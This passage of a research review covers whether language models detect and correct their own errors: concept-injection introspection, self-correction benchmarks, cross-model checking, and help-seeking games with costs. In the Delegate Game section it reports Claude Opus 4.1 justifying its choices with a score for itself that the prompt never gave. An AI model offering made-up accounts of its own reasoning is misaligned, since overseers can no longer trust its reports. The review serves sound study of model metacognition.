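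Training has a large effect on these reports. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B reported injections on about 40% of trials, whether or not there had been one. OLMo 3.1 32B could tell the difference only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced detection in Gemma to features that respond to a disturbance and suppress other features that promote the answer "no". Since removing the refusal direction raised detection so much, a denial may partly reflect a trained reluctance to claim internal states. Likewise, a transcript without "I am not sure" is weak evidence that the model had no internal sign of doubt.

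*Can LLMs Introspect?* questions whether detecting an injection is introspection. In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so accuracy can't show which of the two a model detects. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers added manipulation of the prompt as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

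A general anomaly signal could still help a model correct itself, and would count as monitoring if it tracked wrong answers. But a wrong answer may not be anomalous. A model can produce "1859", a plausible date for the Suez Canal, through ordinary processing, whereas an injected vector is a disturbance that never occurs in normal use. Concept injection shows that internal states can affect some models' self-reports, but not that doubt about a fact does.

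Some researchers have moved away from yes-or-no questions. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters disturb a model's activations for one of several sentences and ask it which one, so a bias towards answering "yes" doesn't help it identify the right sentence.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports the clearest negative result. Across eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, reports of an intervention had an AUROC of about 0.5007, which is practically chance. These models were smaller than those in the table, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In two of the models, however, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) detected the interventions with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, so the information was present inside them. A model that Ferrara trained to report interventions did so almost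 perfectly. Without this training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial, but its stated confidence separated real interventions from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647, so a confidence score can carry information that the answer lacks.

### The neurofeedback study

Injected vectors are artificial, so Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models could report activations that arise normally. They borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a readout of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers showed Llama and Qwen models sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. To produce the labels, they measured the model's activations along a chosen direction and divided the results into two groups. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence without being told what the labels meant.

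Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It was most accurate when the direction corresponded to moral judgment, and less accurate, though still well above chance, when the direction had no clear meaning. An ideal observer of the activations could have done much better. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activations.

The weakness is that the sentence also contains the moral content, so a model could learn that label 1 goes with kind behaviour without monitoring its activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tested this by shuffling the moral labels before using them to find a direction. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always choosing the more common label. For the directions without a clear meaning,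 simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the model or better.

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to control their activations. The effect was fairly large when a model wrote its own sentence, but a model can produce that effect by writing something obviously kind. The effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence. The small effects in *In-Context Neurofeedback* came from a stricter test, in which the model had to repeat one fixed sentence and learned only its score. The expected effect was statistically significant in 45 of 120 tests.

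A follow-up, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), is closer to the Suez case. It tested whether models could report the strength of competing beliefs, such as Paris from the weights and Rome from a false statement in the prompt. The models had some success, and changing their internal state changed their reports. Singh and colleagues replied that classifiers given only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models. They accept that the intervention shows the internal state affects the report, but they argue that the model could still be computing its answer from the names and that the intervention could be disturbing that computation.

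### Explanations after a known error

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) compares what six models said about their mistakes with how well they did on a matching task. Three people aged 17, 28 and 45 had handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" Each model had to match the answers to the writers and state its confidence. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, so a model that associates formality with age would match it to the wrong writer. In most of the experiment, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model to explain its choices.

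The accuracy and confidence figures below are from sessions in which the models received no background about the texts. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33%. The last column counts explanations that contained "stereotype" or a related word, across all sessions with explanations.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
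| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and most confident model, but its explanations were the most self-critical. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate but hardly ever mentioned stereotypes, which suggests that the explanations depended more on each model's style than on its error rate. The result doesn't show that DeepSeek failed to learn from its mistakes, because every session started afresh and it couldn't apply an explanation from one session in the next.

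A study of this size can show that fluent self-criticism and poor judgment occur together in at least one model, but not how often they do. Lee ran 1,081 sessions, but all used the same three texts, and the models might rank differently on others. The word count also doesn't distinguish a model that blames itself from one that mentions stereotypes for another reason.

The study also does not show that DeepSeek's explanations were false, and the model may well have relied on stereotypes. But anyone who knows the correct matches could suggest that explanation, so a further experiment should ask a different model to explain DeepSeek's errors from the transcript and compare the two accounts. As another test, Lee proposes presenting the answers again in a new order within the same session to see whether the model does better. New texts would be better, because otherwise a model could just copy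 the matches it had been shown.

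## Experiments that change the source of feedback

If the model in the Suez example corrects its date of 1859 after consulting a second model, the improvement may come from the second model's knowledge, from seeing the date questioned, or from having another attempt. Experimenters can separate these possibilities by keeping the questions fixed and changing what checks the answers. The checker may be the same model in the same conversation, the same model in a new session, a different model, or a tool.

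### What the early studies found

By 2023, several methods seemed to improve models' reasoning by having them review their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that some of these improvements depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which prevented models from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds of review, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%.

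The largest drop was on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. The wrong options often look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review pushed the model towards another option.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gave the model outside evidence for its review. The model answered a question, wrote search queries to check the answer, read an extract from the top Google result, and then wrote a critique and a new answer. It could do this up to three times. A comparison test kept the same prompt but removed the search engine, so the model had to make up the evidence itself. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched a correct one.

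| Question set | First answer | After review with self-written evidence | After review with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |

On all three sets, most of the improvement came from the search results. In maths, the tool was a program interpreter, and it made much less difference. ChatGPT's score on GSM8K rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. The gain without the interpreter seems to conflict with the decline Huang and colleagues found on the same problems, but here the model was revising short programs and had worked examples of how to criticise them.

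By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, the model should also have been able to use the search engine for its first answer. The CRITIC experiments partly address this objection. When ChatGPT searched from the start, reviewing its answer with search still raised its score from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA. Its score on HotpotQA fell slightly.

Kamoi and colleagues also found studies that had used a poor prompt for the first answer and a better one for the correction. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model had to write text that met certain requirements. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they wrote a clearer first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%, so the earlier gain had come mostly from explaining the task properly.

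After reviewing this literature in 2024, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could usually improve an answer if they received reliable feedback, but had trouble producing that feedback themselves. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. If a model has to combine four numbers to make 24, for example, it can check its answer by doing the arithmetic.

### Unaided revision in newer models

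More recent results mostly fit this exception. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on revising their answers without outside help. The largest gains were on SAT problems, which require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

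Results on questions that are harder to check can look better than they are. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, which is not statistically significant. But the model also changed more than three quarters of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because it had so many wrong answers to change, and a model that discarded its first answer and guessed again might do about as well. In the word game Codenames, the same model changed its clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell. This looks much more like a habit of revising than like monitoring.

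The opposite can also happen, and a model's accuracy can fall even though it is fairly good at choosing which answers to change. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains this with a simple formula. Let *A* be the accuracy of the first answers, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils:

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

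Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered about 89% of the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, a reading test. When it reviewed its answers, it corrected 35.0% of the wrong ones and changed 5.4% of the right ones to wrong ones. Because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones, it made 122 corrections and 159 new errors, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. If its first accuracy had been 50%, the same rates would have raised it by almost 15 points.

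Every BoolQ question has only two possible answers, so these rates are also evidence about monitoring. The model was more than six times as likely to switch a wrong answer as a right one. It may have been able to detect some of its wrong answers, although simply answering a second time would also tend to change the answers to difficult questions more often. A fall in accuracy after revision therefore doesn't show that a model can't detect its errors.

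Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, though not every model on every task. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. On BoolQ, all five revision instructions compared lowered average accuracy across 11 models, but the size of the drop depended on the wording. The neutral instruction lowered accuracy least, while pushing models harder to switch turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

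In some cases the information needed to revise selectively was available, but the model didn't use it well. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer. When Zhang trained a separate classifier to choose which answers to revise, using features of the first response such as confidence, accuracy rose to 86.0%. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory, and on some other tasks the classifier did worse than revising everything.

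The format of the question also affects revision. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form and let them revise their answers for up to five rounds. With open-ended questions, most of the useful corrections came in the first round or two, and later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. With multiple-choice questions, the models rarely changed their answers, so they kept their right answers but also most of their mistakes.

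Detecting an error is not always enough to fix it, at least for small models. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters the correct answers to questions they had missed. Each model had to write itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then try the question again with only the hint. Average accuracy rose by 4.4%, and some of that gain could have come from having a second attempt. Even after seeing the right answer, the models usually couldn't write a hint that helped them correct their mistake.

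### The same error from the user and from the model

A model may fail to correct its own error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests which explanation applies. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui puts the same wrong answer in the model's own reply and lets the model continue from there. The wording is identical except for the markers that indicate whose turn it is, so a model that corrects the user but not itself does not lack the knowledge needed to correct the error.

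Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) ÷ (accuracy when the error is the user's)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 80 of 100 questions when the error is in the user's message, but on only 20 when the error is in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A blind spot of zero would mean that the model did equally well in both cases.

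The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with simple errors, 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error, and 448 solutions with errors that other language models made themselves. Tsui tested 14 open-weight models not trained to reason at length before answering. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. Two closed models also had large blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

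The likely cause is the examples that developers use to train assistants. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However". The typical example contained none in the usual datasets of polished answers, but 30 and 170 in two datasets that reasoning models had generated. After Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Reasoning models already had small blind spots, and a few did slightly better with their own errors than with the user's, so the 64.5% figure does not describe current reasoning models well.

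Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. This is further evidence that the models had the knowledge they needed. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model change a correct answer.

Tsui also looked for the difference inside two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each item, Tsui recorded the model's activations at the last token of the error in both versions and subtracted one set from the other. Tsui calls the average of these differences the conversational-role direction. Activation steering along this direction can make the model process an error in its own reply more as if it had come from the user, without changing the text.

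The models corrected more of their "own" errors as the steering became stronger, up to a point. Very strong steering could reduce accuracy, and on the trivial questions it lowered Llama's from 48.6% to 27.3%. Steering in a random direction generally had little effect. The direction Tsui found with the school maths problems also worked on the other two sets, so it did not depend on a particular kind of error. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so the word seems to trigger correction in another way.

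These results suggest a problem with using knowledge, but they don't show that the models had already detected their errors without reporting them. Steering might release a suppressed correction, or it might cause the model to check an answer it would otherwise have left unchecked. The two versions also differ in that the model begins a new turn after a user's error but continues the same turn after its own. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the turn from the effect of who made the error.

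Tsui wrote the errors into the models' replies, so the blind spot also doesn't measure how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share the models had the knowledge to catch. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, or they may have had it and failed to use it here too.

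This could also explain the Suez correction. The first model might already be able to give the right date if "1859" is presented as somebody else's claim. A harness could do that without a second model by sending the answer back to the first one in a new message.

### A clean context or a different model

To find out what a second model adds, researchers need to compare it with a fresh session of the first. Song (2026) made this comparison in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed the work both in the conversation that had produced it and in new sessions, and three models from other companies also reviewed it, for a total of 900 review sessions.

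The table shows the reviews most useful for comparing these conditions. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its reported errors that matched a planted one.

| Reviewer | What it received | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | The work and the conversation that produced it | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation, second review | The same, plus its first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |
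| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | The work only | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The work only | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The work only | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | The work only | 39.8% | 32.1% |

A single review by Claude scored 1.5 points higher in a new session than in the original conversation, which is not a statistically significant difference. The new session also left out the user's original request, so even this small gain might not come from the clean context. In another condition, Claude received the request in a new session and scored only 23.8%.

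The new Claude session and GPT-5.4 received the same review prompt, so comparing them shows the effect of changing the model. GPT-5.4 scored 3.5 points higher, but this difference was not significant either. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. A different model is therefore not necessarily a better reviewer than a new session of the original model.

The second model was more useful when combined with Claude, because it found partly different errors. In the first run, one review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two new Claude sessions found 64 (42.7%). The difference was statistically significant. Neither an extra attempt nor a clean context explains it, because both pairs used two reviews and no reviewer had seen the original conversation.

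GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, so Song also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, using the 29 pieces of work for which every review had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76. This difference was not significant, so the study doesn't show that having two different models matters more than having a good one. Song also found Claude better at reviewing code and the outside models better at reviewing tutorials, which suggests that the best choice depends on the work.

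The exact figures are uncertain. A program matched reported errors to planted ones by location and keywords, and Song did not check the matches by hand. The work was in Korean, but Claude wrote many of its reviews in English, so the program may have missed some errors that Claude found. Claude's results also varied a lot across its three new-session runs, in which it found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Because the errors were planted, the study also can't show whether Claude would overlook mistakes it had made itself.

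Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested models on naturally occurring errors. They had 37 models judge answers to nine sets of problems. Some judged their own answers, while others judged answers from models in the same family or a different one. The researchers measured the "verifier gain", which is how much more accurate the answers the checker accepts are than the full set of answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

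Models gained most when a model from another family checked their solutions and least when they checked their own. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. Reasoning training made two families of Qwen models better at checking other families' solutions, but reduced what they gained from checking their own.

Reasoning models may gain little from self-checking because they have already corrected the errors they could detect before giving an answer, leaving the harder ones. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. A small gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a reasoning model is bad at finding its mistakes.

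Checkers also helped more with maths, logic and Sudoku than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. The question about the Suez date is factual, so asking the first model to check its answer may help little.

### Repeating an error in a fresh session

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models overlook their own errors only because they recognise them as their own, in which case hiding who wrote an answer would solve the problem. Six models that answer questions about medical images each checked wrong answers from all six in fresh sessions, with no indication of which model had written them.

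All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing the errors were. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

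So a model can favour its own errors without being told they are its own. The simplest explanation is that whatever led it to the wrong answer also makes that answer look right when it checks. Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the question again. In 79.0% of cases it gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. A clean context can remove the influence of the earlier text but doesn't change the model's weights.

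Self-checking was generally unreliable. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. A five-round experiment fed each verdict and explanation back to the model. At the end, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the checker's approval. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them. These were fairly small models working on difficult images, so the rates may not apply to larger models or to text.

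Asking a more specific question helped somewhat. When a second attempt disagreed with the accepted answer, Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the two. In a fresh session, the model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also led it to reject 12.1% of the right ones. The same model could therefore check answers better if it had to look for evidence that might prove them wrong.

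### When different models make the same mistake

A second model is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. Song reports that on the second leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so choosing two strong models from different companies does not guarantee independent mistakes.

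This affects how much the Suez model should trust a second opinion. If the helper also answers "1859", both models may have confused the start of the canal's construction with its opening. If the helper answers "1869", the disagreement at least shows that one of the two models is wrong.

Shared errors can also make a majority vote wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

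### Debate and evidence compared with voting

In a debate, models read one another's answers and may revise their own. A debate could do better than a vote if one model's good argument persuades the rest. But a debate also produces many answers, so a fair test has to compare it with a vote among the same number of answers.

Huang and colleagues ran this comparison on GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5. In the voting method, called self-consistency, one model answers the same question several times and its most common answer is used. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

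| Number of answers generated | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

The debate beat a single answer but did worse than voting with the same number of answers. A second round of debate brought no improvement, while three more votes added almost three points. Huang and colleagues concluded that the debate had mainly helped the models reach agreement. Because the debaters were copies of one 2023 model, the result leaves open whether newer models with different knowledge would gain more from debating.

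Voting also has limits on longer tasks. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks from banking, law and consulting ten times each. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one attempt had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

The researchers then had the same model check the attempts against the source files. In one session it investigated disagreements between the attempts, and in another it looked for evidence against claims that every attempt shared. In their worked example, all the attempts give a company's revenue in dollars, but the source file gives it in euros. Reading the file revealed this error, which another vote could not have found.

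Across five sets of tasks, using this check to select the best attempt raised Claude's average score by 4.1 points over a single attempt. Revising the selected attempt as well brought the gain to 6.4 points. The method beat majority voting on every set, with both Claude and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model checked its own work, so the improvement didn't depend on a second model's knowledge. Part of the gain from selection came from telling the model how to check, since a version with the same files and tools but without those instructions achieved only about half of it.

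## Experiments on when a model asks for help

In the experiments on feedback, researchers decided which answers to check, but in ordinary use a model connected to a helper often decides this itself. If it asks mostly about questions it would get wrong, it may be monitoring its own knowledge. Researchers have therefore let models choose between answering a question and asking for help, sometimes with a penalty for asking.

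### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* introduced the Delegate Game, which Christopher Ackerman based on experiments that let animals skip hard tests. A model and a simulated teammate try to get as many questions right as they can between them. Before the game, the model answers every question alone, so Ackerman knows which ones it gets right. The game opens with a record of 50 other questions of the same kind, which shows the model's own answers, ungraded, and whether the teammate was right each time. The model can count the teammate's successes, but it has to judge its own chances without a score. For each question that follows, it either answers or delegates to the teammate.

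The best strategy is to delegate whenever the teammate is more likely to be right. A model that judges this well can help the team score higher than either player would alone.

Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025 on difficult science problems and obscure factual questions. Both types of question had multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

A model could do fairly well by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore measured how closely delegation matched the model's errors after controlling for subject, human ratings of difficulty, answer type, question length and the share of characters that were not letters. For models that report token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

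The highest result for any model on any question set was about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. A model that would get half the questions right and delegates half would have a simple correlation of 0.3 if it delegated 65% of the questions it would miss and 35% of those it would get right. Many models had a statistically significant relationship, but few had one on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better.

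This measure depends on both the quality of a model's confidence signal and how the model uses it. The token probabilities were often a poor guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75. Ackerman therefore also compared delegation with how evenly a model spread its probability across the answer options when it answered alone. This relationship reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests that some models delegated partly according to their own uncertainty, even though it often failed to identify their errors.

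Response competition could produce the same pattern, because delegating might be the most probable response whenever no answer has a high probability. In a stricter version of the game, several models had to decide whether to answer or delegate before they could give an answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* concludes that frontier models have "limited but real" metacognition. The evidence that it is real is the relationship that remains after the controls. It is limited because that relationship is weak, varies between question sets and rarely helps the team much. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. Most other teams did substantially worse than their better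 player.

Part of the trouble was that models had a general preference for either answering or delegating. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models had a significant bias towards answering in all but one comparison. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, according to *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the experiment. Misjudging the teammate probably wasn't the cause, because the same general pattern appeared in a version without a teammate, in which models could only answer or pass.

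Models also followed misleading cues. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Together, the cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. When Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its choices, it sometimes cited a score for itself that the prompt did not contain. In one explanation it wrote that it had got 32 of the 50 earlier questions right, and in another that it had got 32 wrong.

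Ackerman could control only for measured cues, and acknowledges that developers may have trained some models on which kinds of question they tend to get wrong. The game is still better evidence of monitoring than just a rise in accuracy after a model asks for help, because it records the model's unaided answers and tests the most obvious alternative explanations.

### The expected-score rule

Ackerman's game has no penalty for delegating, but real helpers take time and money. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties for both. A correct answer earns 1 point whether it comes from the model or from an expert, and a wrong answer earns 0. Consulting the expert deducts a fixed fee and a waiting penalty from the score, even if the expert is wrong.

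If the model answers alone, its expected score equals its chance of being right. If it consults the expert, its expected score is the expert's accuracy minus the two costs. So it should ask when

expert accuracy − fee − waiting cost > chance of being right alone

Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer, the expert is right 80% of the time and there is no fee for asking. If waiting for the expert loses the model 0.1 points, asking has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for answering alone, so the model should ask. If waiting loses it 1.5 points, asking has an expected score of 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, so the model should answer alone.

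With the larger penalty for asking for help, the model always scores higher by answering alone, however confident it is. If it asks, it ends up with −0.5 points even when the expert answers correctly, compared with 0 for a wrong answer of its own. Asking for help is therefore a mistake that can't be due to the researchers misjudging the model's confidence.

You and colleagues tested 7 open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. They asked each question under 54 conditions, which combined three levels of expert accuracy, three fees and six waiting costs. The model chose a digit from 1 to 4 to answer or 5 to consult the expert. To apply the rule, the researchers measured each model's confidence with a separate prompt that didn't mention the expert, and rescaled it to match the model's accuracy.

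### What the seven models did

The rule implies that a model should ask for help more often when it is less confident, and every model did. When waiting carried no penalty, the models asked for help on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth, compared with 0% to 52.0% in their most confident tenth. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for the 54 conditions. However, they did not control for cues to a question's difficulty, so this is weaker evidence of monitoring than Ackerman's.

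The models responded much less sensibly to the terms of the consultation. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Condition | What the rule implies | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | Requests fall by 10.1 to 15.6 points | From a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 14.4 |
| Expert accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, with no costs | Requests rise by 42.0 to 72.4 points | From a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6 |
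| Waiting cost is 0.8 | No requests | Requests on 20.3% to 96.2% of trials |
| Waiting cost is 1.5 | No requests | Requests on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials |

Six of the seven models asked for help more often at the highest waiting cost than when waiting was free. Four models also asked slightly less often when the expert became more accurate.

In this report's terms, the models had information they could use for monitoring, but their control was poor. A model that asks for help more often when it is unsure can still ask far too often, because whether it should ask also depends on how reliable the helper is and how much it costs.

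You et al. then tested a wider set of 46 models from nine developers, with an 80% accurate expert and no fee. At the highest waiting cost, where asking guaranteed a loss, 28 models still asked on significantly more than 5% of questions, and 16 of those asked on significantly more than half. The other 18 may have asked rarely or never.

The newest models in this set include OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers also tested with a 95% accurate expert. The researchers used different questions for the two levels of accuracy, so comparing the levels would not isolate the effect of a better expert. The response format also varied between models, so ranking them is risky.

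### Reading the terms and using them

A model might ask too often because it can't work out which choice scores higher. You et al. tested this with 400 numerical problems that contained no knowledge questions. Each problem stated the model's chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the cost.

The seven models could read most of these numbers. Six identified the expert's accuracy every time, and all seven identified the cost at least 97.4% of the time and picked the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to combine the numbers to choose the better action, they were right on only 58.5% to 69.0% of problems, where always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. When the researchers gave them both expected scores, they were right on 83.4% to 99.7%.

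In question answering, the same help made the three tested models less accurate. When the researchers added both expected scores to prompts with science questions, the models' accuracy when answering alone fell by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points in the original version of the task. Unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect. None of the three models gained a significant number of points overall.

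You et al. used activation patching to find where in the model the terms influenced the decision. They ran a model on the same question under two sets of terms, then copied its internal activations at one point from the first run into the second. If the copied activations shift the decision towards the choice from the first run, they carry information that affects the decision. Half of the 36 comparisons produced significant shifts in both directions, as predicted.

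In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, introducing a small cost had made requests for help more common. Copying the activations at either the cost figure or the point where the model gives its response reproduced this shift towards asking. The cost therefore affects these two models' decisions, but in the wrong direction, and the patching doesn't explain why.

### Training models to ask at the right time

You et al. fine-tuned three of the models with three training objectives. They measured success by regret, the expected number of points a model loses by choosing the worse action. Regret fell by 59% to 87% on new questions with costs in the training range.

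But the models also became less consistent after training. If the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking both rise by 0.1, the expected score from asking stays the same, so the decision should too. The researchers grouped such equivalent conditions in threes. Models failed to make the same choice in all three conditions in 5% to 10% of groups before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards.

The two results are compatible because a model that always asks for help is perfectly consistent but often makes the wrong decision. Once a model starts to vary its decisions with the terms, it has more chances to change them when it shouldn't.

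A control experiment with Qwen3-4B suggests that much of the improvement didn't depend on understanding the terms. When the researchers shuffled the accuracies and costs in the training prompts so that they no longer matched the correct decisions, regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% for their main method. A large drop in regret can therefore come mostly from changing how often a model asks for help overall, or which questions it asks about.

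*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a related result for declining to answer. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when an estimate of its own accuracy was high enough. The trained model was better at choosing which questions to answer than a policy based on surface features. But it was no better than a version trained on labels from another model's accuracy, so Moon concluded that it had learned which questions are difficult in general. In a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, training on the model's own accuracy worked slightly better than training on another model's. Comparing the two kinds of labels is a useful check on any claim that training has taught a model to know its own limits.

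### An outside rule

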